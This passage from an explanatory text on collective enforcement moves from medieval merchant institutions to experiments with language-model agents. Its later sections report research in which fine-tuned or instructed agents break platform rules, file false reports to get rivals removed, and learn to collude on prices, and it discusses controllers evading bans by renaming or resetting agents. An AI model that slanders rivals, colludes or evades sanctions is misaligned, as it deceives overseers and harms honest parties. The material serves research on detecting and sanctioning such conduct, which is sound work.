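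Disagreement about what counts as cheating weakens a boycott and also causes false alarms. A merchant's instructions could not cover every delay, spoiled cargo or sudden fall in price. If one merchant blamed agents for selling damaged cloth at once and another blamed them for waiting, an agent could not work for both and avoid suspicion.

Greif describes a body of customary rules, the *merchants' law*, for how Maghribi agents should act when their instructions did not cover a situation. (The "law merchant" in the model of the Champagne fairs is a judge, not a set of rules.) An agent who knows such rules knows in advance how to avoid punishment. The rules also help merchants who were not involved judge what he did. A merchant in Palermo who reads that an agent "behaved badly" in Fustat cannot tell whether she would have objected too, but if she reads that he broke a rule she shares, she knows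 what he did and that others will condemn it.

A good rule lowers p in the formula without lowering q. If it cuts the false alarm rate in the first table from 20% to 5%, an honest agent's loss falls from 2 to 0.36 a season. A rule can only do this if it refers to things others can check, such as whether the agent sold in front of witnesses. A rule like "get the best price you can" leaves as much room for dispute as having no rule.

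But agents who fear punishment will follow a checkable rule even when breaking it would serve the merchant better. Suppose the custom is to sell a cargo as soon as it arrives, and an agent has good reason to think that waiting a month would raise his merchant's profit by 3. His share is a tenth, so he would gain 0.3. If waiting makes merchants ten percentage points more likely to flag him, and punishment costs him 7.3, he expects to lose 0.73 by waiting, so he sells at once. To make him wait, the merchant would have to offer him about a quarter of the extra profit.

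The rule in this example saves 1.64 a season by preventing false alarms but loses 3 whenever an agent passes up a better price, so it is worth having if better prices are available on fewer than about 55% of shipments. In a trade where prices change quickly and agents know much more than merchants, a strict rule could easily cost more than the mistakes it prevents.

Khalluf ben Musa seems to have faced this choice when he sold his partner's pepper at a low price because he feared suspicion. He later shared the gain from his own pepper, but an agent who cared only about avoiding blame could have kept it.

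A merchant can exempt her agent from the custom by writing to him beforehand that he may wait to sell. She will then not suspect him for selling late, but another merchant who hears about the late sale and not about her permission may still count it against him.

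## Making the agent's group pay

A merchant who wants to start a boycott may know only that the man who cheated her came from Florence, and he may have given a false name. Other Florentines can more easily find out who he was, and they can fine him or take his house. Collective responsibility gives them a reason to do so, because the merchant's court makes them pay for his cheating.

### Debts between medieval towns

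Greif argues that European merchants traded with strangers on this basis for much of the late Middle Ages. He calls the arrangement the *community responsibility system* and describes it in *The Empirical Method of Comparative and Historical Institutional Analysis*, part of his book *Institutions and the Path to the Modern Economy*. Most towns in western Europe had become self-governing *communes*, whose members knew each other and whose courts could use force only inside the town. Merchants from distant communes nevertheless lent each other money and sold goods for later delivery.

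Suppose a Florentine borrows 60 in London and goes home without repaying. In Greif's account, the lender can recover her money in five steps.

1. She complains to the London court, which checks her claim. She has to show which town the borrower came from, but she needn't have known anything about his past when she made the loan.
2. The London court demands compensation from Florence. If the Florentines refuse, it seizes the goods of any Florentine who happens to be in London.
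3. The owners of the goods, and everyone else in Florence who trades with London, now want their own court to act.
4. The Florentine court investigates, fines the debtor and sends the money to London.
5. The London court pays the lender and releases the goods.

Florence can avoid paying only if its merchants stop going to London. If that trade is worth 50 a year to them and δ is 0.9, they would give up 450 to save 60. The debtor therefore knows his own court will make him pay, so he gains nothing by defaulting, and a Londoner can safely lend to a Florentine she has never met.

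This works even if the courts are biased. Local elites ran them, and Greif thinks they usually favoured their own people. A Florentine court that cares only about Florentines still compensates the Londoner, because otherwise other Florentines would lose their trade.

The system also deals with debtors who are about to retire. In Greif's formal model, each trader has a limited career, so lending to individuals collapses in the same way as trade with a known final shipment. But a town always has younger members who will trade for years, so its court still has future trade to lose.

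Greif uses this point against the model by Milgrom and colleagues in which a judge keeps a list of cheats. He also doubts that a judge at a fair could have known whom to list. Identity papers had no pictures and people often forged them, a merchant could send an agent in his place, and a peasant from a nearby village could borrow once and disappear. A town's members could identify each other more reliably, and outsiders could not easily join. To become a citizen of Venice, a newcomer had to pay taxes there for at least ten years, and citizenship in Genoa took three years.

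The lender's court may also be tempted to cheat. If ten Florentines have goods worth 50 each in London, and a fifth of the value is lost in storage, the Londoners could gain 400 by inventing a default. They refrain only if future trade with Florence is worth more to them. Greif's basic model also assumes that the two courts always agree about what happened.

His evidence comes mainly from Florence and England. He concedes that court bias against foreign merchants is hard to document, because his theory predicts that even biased courts would have treated them fairly. He relies instead on signs of bias in other cases, such as German courts that discriminated against peasants and minor nobles from elsewhere. The Champagne fair-wardens' letters, described earlier, are further evidence that whole towns faced threats over one merchant's debt.

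### Why the system declined

By the late thirteenth century the system was in decline in the places Greif studied, and he suggests this was partly because it had helped trade and towns to grow. With more trading towns, merchants had more alternatives if one town shut them out, so the threat was weaker. If the Florentines could replace nine-tenths of their London trade elsewhere, losing London would cost them 45 instead of 450, and they would no longer pay a debt of 60.

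Growth also divided the towns. A rich merchant whom foreigners trusted personally gained little from the system, yet he had the most goods for a foreign court to seize. In a town with many small traders he hardly knew, he had good reason to prefer that each man answer for his own debts. Greif cites the growing differences among merchants as one reason the system became politically harder for towns to sustain.

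A third difficulty was knowing who belonged to a town. Greif (1997), in *On the Social Foundations and Historical Development of Institutions*, relates trade between strangers to what people commonly know about each other's communities. Everyone in a small town knows who its members are, but in a large town with many migrants, an impostor can more easily borrow in the town's name, and the town can more plausibly refuse to pay by claiming that the debtor was an impostor.

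*On the Evolution of Collective Enforcement Institutions* (Masten and Prüfer, 2014) offers a different explanation. In its model, courts and communities support different kinds of dealings, but having courts makes community enforcement less effective. The paper links the later move to state courts to changes in the costs and risks of long-distance trade, caused partly by better ships. The two explanations are compatible, since Greif also says that replacing the system required a government able to enforce individual responsibility over a wide area. He notes that the old system remained effective long after its formal abolition, so changing the law was not enough to end it.

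### Policing at home or a feud

London seized Florentine goods to make the Florentines punish their own debtor. An injured group could instead retaliate against anyone from the other group, without trying to make that group punish the wrongdoer. The political scientists James Fearon and David Laitin compared these two arrangements in a 1996 study of peace between ethnic groups. In a *spiral equilibrium*, a quarrel between two people quickly draws in both groups, and fear of this keeps people honest. Under *in-group policing*, people overlook a wrong by a member of the other group because they expect his own group to find and punish him. Fearon and Laitin concluded that either can keep the peace, and gave historical examples of both.

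A simple calculation shows when each threat is strong enough to deter cheating. Suppose everyone has one dealing per season, sometimes with their own group and sometimes with the other. An honest dealing earns 1, cheating earns 1 more, and δ is 0.9. After someone cheats a member of the other group, either the two groups stop dealing with each other for five seasons, or the cheater's own group refuses to deal with him for that long.

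| Share of dealings that are with the other group | Cost of a feud to the cheat | Cost of exclusion by his own group |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.37 | 3.32 |
| 50% | 1.84 | 1.84 |
| 90% | 3.32 | 0.37 |

When the groups rarely deal with each other, a cheat loses less from a feud than he gained by cheating, so only policing by his own group deters him. That policing fails against a trader who earns nearly all his living from outsiders, because his own group has little to withhold from him.

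When half of all dealings are with the other group, the threat of a feud and the threat of policing both deter cheating, but mistakes do far more damage under a feud. Suppose each group has 100 members and one honest dealing in a thousand looks like cheating. With 50 dealings between the groups each season, a mistake starts a feud about once every 20 seasons of peace, and the groups spend about a fifth of their time feuding. Under policing, the same mistakes exclude each person less than 0.3% of the time.

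But policing requires more of both groups. The victim's group has to hold back even though it may not see the culprit punished, and the culprit's own group has to punish him for something that did its members no harm. His group may do so because it fears a feud otherwise, much as the Florentine court acts because it fears losing trade. The Kenyan school committees described earlier are only indirect evidence for this, since they dealt with parents who had not paid their share, not with wrongs against another group.

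### How a bad name outlasts the people who earned it

Outsiders can also harm a group without meaning to punish anyone. If they know little about a member's past, they judge him partly by how others in the group have behaved. *A Theory of Collective Reputations* (Tirole 1993, published as an article in 1996) studies how such a *collective reputation* affects members' reasons to be honest. Tirole considers cases in which outsiders know something about each member's past but not everything. They could ignore the group's reputation if they knew everything, and no member would have a reason to protect it if outsiders knew nothing about individual members.

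In his model, some agents are always honest, some always cheat, and the rest are *opportunists*, who do whichever pays better. Every season each agent meets a new principal, who can give him either a job that requires trust or a safer, less profitable job. She may find out that he has cheated before, but she doesn't know how long he has been working. Some agents leave each season, and newcomers of the same three types replace them.

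These figures are illustrative, not Tirole's. Suppose 40% of agents are always honest, 10% always cheat and 50% are opportunists. A tenth of all agents leave each season. If an agent has ever cheated, each later principal has a 50% chance of finding out. The trusted job pays an agent 10 more than the safe one, and cheating gains him 3 in either job. The principal gains 1 by trusting an honest agent and loses 4 by trusting a cheat, so she has to be at least 80% sure that he won't cheat before she trusts him. The agent has a discount factor of 0.9 and a 90% chance of still working next season, so he values money due then at 0.81 of its amount.

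If the opportunists are honest, 94% of the agents with no known misconduct are honest, so principals trust them. An opportunist who starts cheating can expect to gain 15.8 over his career and lose 21.3 because some principals find out, so he stays honest. If all opportunists cheat, only 55% of the agents with no known misconduct are honest. Principals then trust nobody, and an opportunist gains nothing from a clean record. Either situation can persist with the same people.

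Suppose that the opportunists have been honest, but for one season cheating is so profitable that they all cheat. The gain returns to 3 the next season, but those who cheated keep cheating because their records are already spoiled. Even if every opportunist among the newcomers were honest, principals could be only 62% sure of an agent who looked clean, and they would not reach 80% until the eighth season. A newcomer gains 12.2 by cheating in the seven seasons before that, while the trust he loses afterwards is worth at most 6.0 to him. So he cheats too, and the newcomers after him face the same suspicion and make the same choice, which means that opportunists still cheat long after everyone from the bad season has gone.

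A short crackdown does not undo the damage. In this example, if the authorities stop all opportunists from cheating for two seasons, newcomers still do better to cheat as soon as the crackdown ends. A three-season crackdown could give them a reason to stay honest, if they expected others to do the same. Tirole found that a one-season campaign can fail in this way, but he called his model an example, not proof that corruption generally spreads faster than it recedes.

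The result depends on principals being unable to tell newcomers from agents who joined earlier. If newcomers could prove when they arrived, principals would know they took no part in the bad season. Of these newcomers, 90% would be honest or have a reason to become honest, which is more than the 80% that principals require. A reliable record of when each agent joined could therefore keep newcomers from inheriting the group's bad reputation.

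Tirole applies the same reasoning to a firm whose customers know its brand but not which worker made the product. The firm can dismiss careless workers, but if it already has a bad reputation, its products sell for less and its jobs are worth less to workers, so they have less to fear from dismissal. After a period of lax management, dismissing only the workers it catches may never restore its reputation. Tirole says the firm's only chance may then be to dismiss everyone, including the honest workers.

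### Why large groups need individual evidence

The firm would do better to know which workers were careless. *Repeated Games with Many Players* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2026) shows that this kind of knowledge becomes necessary as a group grows. The paper begins with an alarm that goes off if anyone in a group cheats. A perfectly accurate alarm can keep a group of any size honest, because each member knows that his own cheating would set it off. But if each member also has a small chance of setting it off by accident, the alarm will almost always go off in a large group anyway, so one member's cheating hardly changes the chance that it does.

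Their main results concern groups in which such accidents happen independently to each member. Let N be the number of members and C the amount of information that the group's signals can carry each period about how every member's conduct turned out. Information theorists call C the *channel capacity*. Cooperation is impossible if

(1 − δ)N / C

is large. A group that doubles in size therefore needs about twice as much information, or members who are about twice as patient as measured by 1/(1 − δ). Spreading the same information around more widely does not help, because the result also holds when a mediator sees all the signals and tells each member what to do.

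Random audits come close to the best use of limited information. If the group reveals the conduct of a few members, chosen at random each period, cooperation is possible when (1 − δ)N log N / C is small enough. Because log N grows slowly, the condition known to be sufficient is only slightly stronger than the necessary one. A group that cannot watch everyone can therefore check some members closely and punish those it catches.

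Sugaya and Wolitzky also examine punishments that raise or lower everyone's prospects together, as a price war does in a cartel. These are impractical for large groups because they work only if 1/(1 − δ) grows exponentially with group size, however accurately members can observe each other's conduct.

We can see why by extending an earlier example, in which principals flag 5% of honest agents and 60% of cheats, and an agent gains 4 by cheating. Suppose the principals now punish the whole group whenever the total number of flags is suspiciously high. The table gives illustrative calculations of the lightest punishment per member that would deter one agent from cheating while the rest are honest.

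| Who is punished | Chance of punishment if all are honest | Chance if one agent cheats | Punishment per member | Cost to an honest agent per season |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the flagged agent | 5% | 60% for the cheat | 7.3 | 0.36 |
| All 10 agents, after 2 flags | 8.6% | 25% | 24 | 2.1 |
| All 100 agents, after 9 flags | 6.3% | 9.8% | 116 | 7.3 |
| All 10,000 agents, after 536 flags | 5.3% | 5.6% | about 1,500 | about 80 |

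In the largest group, one agent's cheating raises the chance of punishment by only about a quarter of a percentage point. The principals could spare honest agents by waiting for far more flags before punishing the group, but one agent's cheating would then raise the chance of punishment even less. To reduce each honest agent's loss to 7.3, they would need a punishment whose size runs to more than 70 digits, far more than any agent's place in the trade is worth.

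Large groups that cooperate successfully tend to punish individuals. Sugaya and Wolitzky give the example of the federation of maple syrup producers in Quebec, a government-approved cartel with over 7,000 members that accounts for more than 90% of Canadian production. It monitors each producer's sales. It can search rule-breakers' premises, impound their syrup and fine them, and they can eventually lose their farms. Fear that one violation will start a price war doesn't seem to be why producers follow the rules.

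This is consistent with Greif's account of the medieval towns. The London court made Florentines in general pay, but the Florentine court then fined the debtor himself. The group penalty shifted the job of finding him to people better placed to do it. If Florence had grown so large that its court could not identify him either, a dishonest borrower would have had very little to fear from the seizures.

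Identifying the culprit may not be enough if the group cannot penalize him. *Bad Apples in Symmetric Repeated Games* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2022) considers large groups in which some members never contribute to a common project, whatever the incentives. It shows that voluntary contributions then fail even if the group can pay rewards to each contributor, but the project can succeed if the group can penalize those who don't contribute. The communes could impose such penalties because their courts could use force.

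### Whether the innocent should pay

The London court seizes the Florentine's goods to influence people in another town, even though he has not borrowed anything and the court knows he is innocent. Merchants who dismiss an honest agent after a false alarm at least believe that he may have cheated.

Defenders of collective responsibility can reply that the punished member chose to belong to the group. A foreigner who spent years acquiring Genoese citizenship accepted its risks along with advantages such as credit abroad. But someone born in Genoa made no such choice, and he could leave only by giving up his citizenship and starting again as an outsider elsewhere. The system worked best where membership was hard to fake, but the same barriers made it hard to leave, which weakens this defence. The defence fails completely for ethnic groups, and it would be hard to apply to instances of a single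 AI model.

A better reply is that insiders can prevent the harm, but only some of them can. The Florentine court can fine debtors, and a family may be able to restrain a reckless son, but a cloth merchant who happens to be in London can do neither. If the aim is to make people with influence use it, London should demand the money from the town's treasury or from a guild that represents its merchants. A debt of 60 would then cost each of 1,000 members 0.06, instead of falling on whoever was in London that week. If the town refuses, London may still have to seize someone's goods, but that person then has a claim against his own town as well as against the debtor.

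Compensation can remove much of the remaining injustice. Suppose the court holds a merchant's goods, worth 60, until Florence pays, and they lose a fifth of their value in storage. The Florentine court can fine the debtor 72, then give 60 to the lender and 12 to the merchant. An honest newcomer in the example based on Tirole's model has no such remedy. He loses 10 every season because principals distrust his group, and nobody has taken anything from him that a court could order returned.

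Collective pressure can also lead insiders to punish the wrong person. The Florentine court wants to reopen trade with London, and in Greif's model an investigation costs it money, so it may fine an unpopular man with few friends instead of finding the real debtor. The Londoners get their 60 either way and may never learn of the mistake. But if the court fines innocent people as readily as debtors, a Florentine loses nothing extra by defaulting, and the seizures no longer deter anyone. To prevent this, the court has to prove its case against a man and let him answer it before fining him.

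## What experiments with language-model agents show

A Florentine debtor pays because he expects his own court to fine him if he doesn't, but a software agent may have no such expectation. Many of these agents run on a *language model*, which is trained to predict text, and some start each task with no memory of the last one. A sanction can still have any of four effects.

- It can *deter* the agent, which behaves better because it expects to lose something otherwise. The agent has to learn of the threat before it acts, for instance from its instructions, and has to give weight to the loss.
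- It can *remove* the agent, whether or not the agent understands what has happened.
- It can lead to *retraining*, in which a developer changes the model's weights so that it acts differently.
- It can change the *controller's* choices. A firm that loses money when principals ban its agent may supervise the agent more closely or replace it.

The honesty wage matters only where there is deterrence, of the agent itself or of a controller who decides what it does.

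*Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) describes three kinds of sanction against software agents that collude. Reward penalties lower the score that a learning agent is trained to raise. Capability sanctions take away tools, shared memory or communication channels. Participation sanctions limit whom the agent can deal with, from confining it to low-value partners to excluding it permanently, so a collective boycott is a sanction of this kind.

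The same sanction can have different effects on different agents. Idowu and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Chica and colleagues of pricing programs that learned by trial and error to keep prices high. Building a penalty for above-average prices into the learning rule reduced collusion, and large penalties almost eliminated it. Because the penalty worked by changing what the programs learned, the study is evidence about retraining and provides little evidence about how a finished model responds to a threat.

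In *Deliberative Curation*, Johnson (2026) proposes how AI agents could jointly run a knowledge base and concludes that sanctions cannot rely on deterrence alone. An agent without memory may not know that it was sanctioned a round earlier, so the system has to enforce restrictions. Johnson calls this *containment*. For example, a limit on how often an agent can contribute slows down the harm even if the agent learns nothing from it.

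Idowu and colleagues also describe the limits of sanctions. It is very hard to tell which weights or training episodes produced a collusive outcome. This is a bigger problem for a developer who wants to retrain the model than for a principal who only wants to keep it out. Harsh penalties may make agents avoid legitimate cooperation. A controller can also get around a ban by changing the agent slightly and bringing it back as a new one.

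### Reports as weapons

Removal helps only if the system removes the right agents. Ye and Steinhardt (2026) tested this in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* with competing agents that can report each other to their shared platform. As in a collective boycott, an agent can lose all its future business over a single report. But here the reports come from rivals, who often have more to gain from a false accusation than a principal does.

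| Setting | Agents | Task in each round | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social media marketing | 16, 32 or 64 | Write a post that advertises a product | Votes from 64 simulated users |
| Chatbot services | 16, 32 or 64 | Answer the same request as a random opponent | 1 for winning the vote of five simulated users |
| Fishery | 4 to 20 | Take up to 100 fish from a lake that starts with 3,000 | Fish caught |

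Each setting has written rules adapted from real ones, such as Meta's advertising policies. A run lasts 15 rounds, and the main results combine eight random seeds.

Half of the agents in each run are bad actors, which the researchers produced in two ways. In some runs they *fine-tuned*, or trained further, the model Qwen3-Next-80B on bad advice and insecure code. Neither is related to the three settings, but earlier research had found that such narrow training can make a model misbehave on unrelated tasks. In other runs they instead instructed the model to win at all costs, and in some versions they also hinted at or ordered misuse of the reporting system.

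Under the simplest rule, the platform removes any agent that another agent reports. The fine-tuned bad agents broke the rules more often than the good ones in all three settings. In the marketing and chatbot settings they also filed many false reports against competitors, and the platform removed good agents nearly as fast as bad ones. In the fishery their reports were mostly accurate, so the platform removed bad agents faster and kept more of the good ones.

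Ye and Steinhardt attribute the difference to incentives. A marketer gains by getting rid of any rival, because users then have fewer posts to choose from. In the fishery, overfishing reduces everyone's future catch, so even a selfish agent has reason to report the real offenders. This explanation is plausible, but the settings differ in other ways. Fishers can see what everyone caught, whereas marketers see only the most popular posts, so it is harder for them to report accurately.

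In the fishery, agents instructed to behave badly filed far more false reports than the fine-tuned agents did, even when they were told only to win at all costs. The platform removed most of the agents, and the fishery collapsed within three rounds.

The main results held when the researchers fine-tuned a different model, GPT-OSS-120B. In the marketing setting, doubling the fine-tuning data from 10,000 to 20,000 examples led to more false reports. Adding competitors made no clear difference in any setting. Ye and Steinhardt suggest that false reports may be advantageous regardless of the number of competitors, or that these models are not sophisticated enough to adjust to that number.

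### Five ways to handle a report

Ye and Steinhardt compared five rules, the simplest of which is Naive. Under the second, Checked, a small language model reviews the accused agent's last three rounds, and the platform removes the agent only if this checker finds a clear violation. Checked has no penalty for false reports, so a bad agent can try again in the next round. The third rule, Backfire, therefore also removes the reporter if the checker rejects its report. Like the fine that Jurca and Faltings proposed, this rule can punish honest reporters too, because good agents and the checker both make mistakes.

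The other two rules give each agent a reliability score. If the checker has confirmed v of an agent's reports and rejected f, its score under the rule called RepVote is

(2 + v) / (3 + v + f).

A new agent starts with a score of 2/3. When one agent reports another, the platform adds the reporter's score to the accused agent's suspicion total, and calls the checker once that total reaches 2/3. A new agent's report is enough by itself to start a check. After one false report, the agent's score falls to 1/2, and its next report leads to a check only if there is another report against the same agent.

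An agent can exploit RepVote by filing two true reports for every false one, which keeps its score at 2/3 indefinitely. The fifth rule, EscRepVote, prevents this by making each false report count for more than the last. The first counts as three, the second as six and the third as nine, so the score becomes

(2 + v) / (3 + v + 3f(f + 1)/2).

An agent with ten true reports and five false ones scores 0.67 under RepVote and 0.21 under EscRepVote. The formulas also imply that an agent filing 300 reports could include 100 false ones under RepVote and keep its score at 2/3 or above, but only nine under EscRepVote.

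To compare the rules, Ye and Steinhardt tracked the detection rate and the false alarm rate as removals accumulated. They counted an agent as a violator if a larger language model judged that it had broken a rule at least once in the run. In the table, 1 is equivalent to removing agents at random, and 2 means that the platform removed, on average, twice as large a share of violators as random removal would have at the same false alarm rate. The first three columns are for fine-tuned bad agents, and the last two cover all 12 combinations of setting and type of bad agent.

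| Rule | Marketing | Chatbots | Fishery | Lowest of 12 | Highest of 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 1.33 | 1.10 | 3.14 | 0.74 | 3.14 |
| Checked | 1.89 | 1.89 | 3.76 | 0.92 | 5.07 |
| Backfire | 1.95 | 0.72 | 4.23 | 0.72 | 6.83 |
| RepVote | 2.30 | 1.41 | 7.65 | 1.25 | 7.65 |
| EscRepVote | 2.76 | 2.39 | 4.47 | 1.77 | 4.47 |

According to Ye and Steinhardt, their best rule has half the false alarm rate of Naive at the same detection rate. EscRepVote was first or second in 11 of the 12 combinations. Backfire did best when bad agents had explicit orders to abuse the reporting system, because agents that lie constantly soon get themselves removed. But it did worse than random removal in the chatbot setting with fine-tuned agents. A platform that doesn't know what kind of bad agents it will face is therefore safer with EscRepVote.

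EscRepVote's penalty keeps growing for honest reporters too, a weakness that 15 rounds would probably not reveal. By the formula, the score of an agent that is wrong in one report out of 20 falls below 2/3 after about 120 reports and keeps falling. A platform that ran for years would have to let old mistakes expire, or it would end up ignoring its most experienced reporters.

The comparison also measures only how accurately the platform removes agents, not whether the threat of removal made any of them behave better. The platform shows agents a list of banned agents each round, but not who reported whom or which reports the checker confirmed, so a liar can't directly tell that its score has dropped. The scores limit the damage a liar does by giving its reports less weight, but they probably do little to discourage it from lying.

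Idowu and colleagues also propose granting immunity to the first colluding agent that reports its partners and adding dedicated whistleblower agents. The results above show why the platform would need a way to check accusations if agents gain by making them.

### Whether punishment makes agents cooperate

Economists often study punishment with a *public goods game*, in which each player can keep their money or pay it into a common pool that grows and is then shared equally. The group earns the most if everyone pays in, but each player earns more by keeping their money. In human groups, contributions usually decline over time unless players can punish each other.

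Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, had seven copies of a language model play such a game for 15 rounds. In each round, every agent received 20 tokens and chose between a group with sanctions and one without. Each group's pool grew by 60% before its members shared it. In the group with sanctions, an agent could then spend a token to add one token to another agent's total or remove three. The table compares some of the models with people in an earlier experiment by Gürerk and colleagues.

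| Players | Average contribution | Choices of the group with sanctions | Punishments per reward | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 18.3 | 93% (final rounds) | 1.66 | not given |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 99.6% | 0.06 | 46.8 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 97.5% | 0.00 | 48.1 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28% | 0.60 | 39.8 |
| o3-mini, low reasoning effort | 9.3 | 43% | 0.22 | 43.7 |
| o3-mini, high reasoning effort | 12.6 | 70% | 0.88 | 37.0 |

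The models that cooperated best hardly punished anyone and relied on rewards instead. Piedrahita and colleagues conclude that reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, cooperate less than ordinary ones. In their results, though, o3-mini contributed more at higher reasoning effort. Even so, at high effort its agents earned less on average than the 40 tokens each would have had if nobody had contributed. Only punishment can bring the average that low in this game, because each token spent on it destroys three more. All of these models are from 2024 or early 2025, so newer ones may behave differently.

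The game also made boycotts impossible. Agents saw each other under new random identifiers in every round, so they could not build reputations or recognise repeat offenders.

Later experiments compared games with and without punishment, and mostly found that punishment did not help. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) reports that costly punishment lowered contributions in four of the nine models for which a comparison was possible. Contributions fell furthest in the models that punished most (a correlation of −0.84) and stayed level in the two that never punished. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026), punishment also reduced contributions slightly. Agents that contributed more were punished more in models with 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters, which would explain why punishment didn't encourage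 contributions.

*Bias Cascade* (2026) describes a case where punishment did work. Without punishment, contributions fell from 46% to zero in five rounds. With it, they rose from 49% to 56% and stayed there, although no agent used it again after the initial punishment. We would expect this from deterrence, but the result comes from a single run with one random seed.

When agents design their own rules, they seem to leave punishment to a central authority. *Internal vs. External* (2026) describes 30 runs in which agents deliberated about how to govern themselves. They proposed many penalties, but all were for the simulation or an overseer to impose, and none required an agent to punish another at a loss to itself. The lack of such penalties doesn't rule out a boycott of the kind Greif described, in which a merchant refuses to hire a known cheat because hiring him would cost her more.

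### Gossip among agents that never meet twice

The experiment in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) is closer to a boycott. Agents play a donation game in pairs, in which one can pay a cost c to give the other a larger benefit b. The donor becomes the receiver in the next round, and no two agents meet twice. The receiver can broadcast a message about the donor to everyone, in a tone that ranges from praise to harsh criticism.

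If agents refuse to give to anyone whom others have reported as selfish, a donor who gives loses c now and gets b a round later, which is worthwhile if the discount factor is at least c/b. For example, if the donor gives up 1 and the recipient gets 2, the discount factor has to be at least a half. Zhu and colleagues prove that this condition is enough for cooperation to be an equilibrium if the game has no known end. But everyone refusing to give is also an equilibrium, so we cannot predict from theory alone which one language models will reach.

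Zhu and colleagues tested eight models in a giving game and in other games, including a simulated market. Without gossip, DeepSeek-V3.1 Chat and Llama 4 Maverick never gave anything in the giving game, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite gave 8% of the time and GPT-4o mini 36%. They report that gossip consistently increased cooperation and that agents gradually shut out those who kept refusing to give. Good-or-bad labels could not fully replace the written messages, perhaps because the messages also explained what a sender objected to.

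This experiment is the best evidence here that language-model agents respond to deterrence. Reasoning models cooperated when a good reputation would benefit them later and held back when it wouldn't, whereas ordinary chat models often gave even when giving didn't benefit them. But every agent had instructions to pursue its own long-term gain, so the experiment shows that some models can follow this kind of incentive when given that goal.

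Zhu and colleagues also found that false gossip did little harm, because agents could compare messages with their own experience. In two of Ye and Steinhardt's settings, however, false reports did severe harm. One likely reason for the difference is that a receiver in the donation game gains little by slandering a donor it will never meet again, while a marketer gains by removing a rival. The penalties also differ, since an agent can ignore a message it doubts, but under the Naive rule the platform acts on every report.

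A model can also become cooperative through training. *The Reciprocity Gradient* (2026) examines whether agents can discover cooperation based on reputation through training alone. It contrasts this with the work of Zhu and colleagues, whose models were already capable before they exchanged any gossip. Dasgupta and Musolesi (2023), in *Investigating the Impact of Direct Punishment on the Emergence of Cooperation*, studied agents that learned from rewards and penalties over many games. These agents cooperated most, and learned to do so fastest, when both victims and third parties could punish. But they earned more in total when only victims could, probably because punishment lowers the rewards of both the agent that punishes and the one it punishes.

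Such training changes an agent's behavior even if the agent never anticipates a penalty. Boycotting a finished model does not do this unless a developer uses the record of its misconduct to retrain it.

### Sanctions that nobody triggered

Johnson tested his proposal in a simulation with 100 agents. They followed fixed scripts, such as voting honestly, approving everything or building up trust and then abusing it, and did not use language models. Agents reviewed entries for a knowledge base over 500 rounds, and those that broke rules often enough within 50 rounds would face a series of sanctions, from warnings to a ban. Johnson ran the simulation 30 times with a moderate number of troublemakers and 30 times with many.

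Johnson reports that no agent reached even the first level of sanctions in any run, and that switching sanctions off changed none of the results. He suggests that sanctions may have been unnecessary because the system gives less weight to the votes of agents with poor records, or that the thresholds may have been too lenient. However, his tables list 3.3% and 6.8% of honest or malfunctioning agents as having received second-level sanctions or worse. This contradicts his text, and the figures are the same with sanctions switched off, so they cannot be a real false alarm rate.

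Johnson acknowledges that his simulation does not test the value of the sanctions. Its scripted agents do not change their plans out of fear of a ban, so it cannot show deterrence of the kind Greif described among the Maghribis, where a threat that works may never have to be carried out. The simulation does support his proposals to weight votes by reputation and to hide votes from agents who have not yet voted. With a moderate number of troublemakers, 82.6% of the entries that agents accepted were good. That share fell to 79.4% without reputation-weighted votes and to 74.4% when agents could see each other's votes before casting their own.

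### Goals that come from the experimenter

In most of these experiments, the researchers chose the agents' goals. They can use these simulations to find flaws in a reporting system and to compare two rules under the same conditions, but not to measure how often deployed agents would exploit the flaws. Ye and Steinhardt also made half of their agents bad. On a platform with fewer bad agents, a larger share of the agents removed would be innocent.

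Small changes in the instructions can also affect the results. In early trials of the chatbot setting, Ye and Steinhardt found that agents rarely thought about reporting anyone, even after obvious violations, so they told all agents to consider how to improve their standing and whether their last opponent had done something they should report. The number of true and false reports in that setting depends partly on this reminder.

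Deployed agents also get their goals from someone, so an instruction to maximise engagement is realistic enough, but the simulations leave out the controller. A firm that loses sales because a platform has banned its agent can rewrite the agent's instructions, switch to another model or appeal. In the simulations, a removed agent earns nothing more, and nobody loses money or has to decide what to do next. The simulations therefore provide no evidence about how sanctions affect controllers, who can plan further ahead than an agent with five rounds of memory.

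To test deterrence directly, researchers would run the same agents with and without the threat of removal and count how often they broke the rules before the first removal. Testing the effect on controllers would require people or firms that run agents with their own money at risk and can change those agents between rounds.

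## When a punished agent can start again

In the experiments with reporting rules, an agent earned nothing more after the platform removed it. Outside a simulation, the controller can often bring a banned agent back by giving it a new name, erasing its memory or changing its model's weights. The ban's effect then depends on who still bears the loss and whether the agent would cheat again.

### A new name, an erased memory or changed weights

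Suppose a software agent sells goods for many merchants and, like the man in the foreign port, reports a price of 90 for goods it sold for 150. If its controller only renames it, the agent has the same weights, memory and instructions as before, so we should expect it to cheat again. The controller keeps the 60 difference but loses the old name's record and whatever it takes to build another. Changing names this way is called an *identity reset*, or *whitewashing*, and human cheats have long done it too.

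Erasing the agent's memory can help if it cheated because of something it picked up on the job, such as a false instruction that a dishonest customer planted in its notes. But if the cause is in the weights, the agent will tend to cheat again in the same situation. Erasure also removes anything the agent learned from its punishment, and perhaps the evidence of what it did. But as long as the agent keeps its name, the controller still loses business from merchants who refuse to deal with that agent.

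Only changing the weights, by retraining or switching to another model, can remove a tendency in the model itself. The change may fail, or add a new fault, as further training did to Ye and Steinhardt's bad agents. Whoever retrains the model pays for the retraining, and the controller also loses sales if merchants continue to avoid the name.

| Cause of the cheating | After a new name | After erasing memory | After changing weights |
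|---|---|---|---|
| The controller's instructions | Remains | Remains, if the controller repeats them | Remains, though another model may refuse them |
| Something in the agent's memory | Remains | Gone | Remains, though another model may not act on it |
| A tendency in the weights | Remains | Remains | May be gone |

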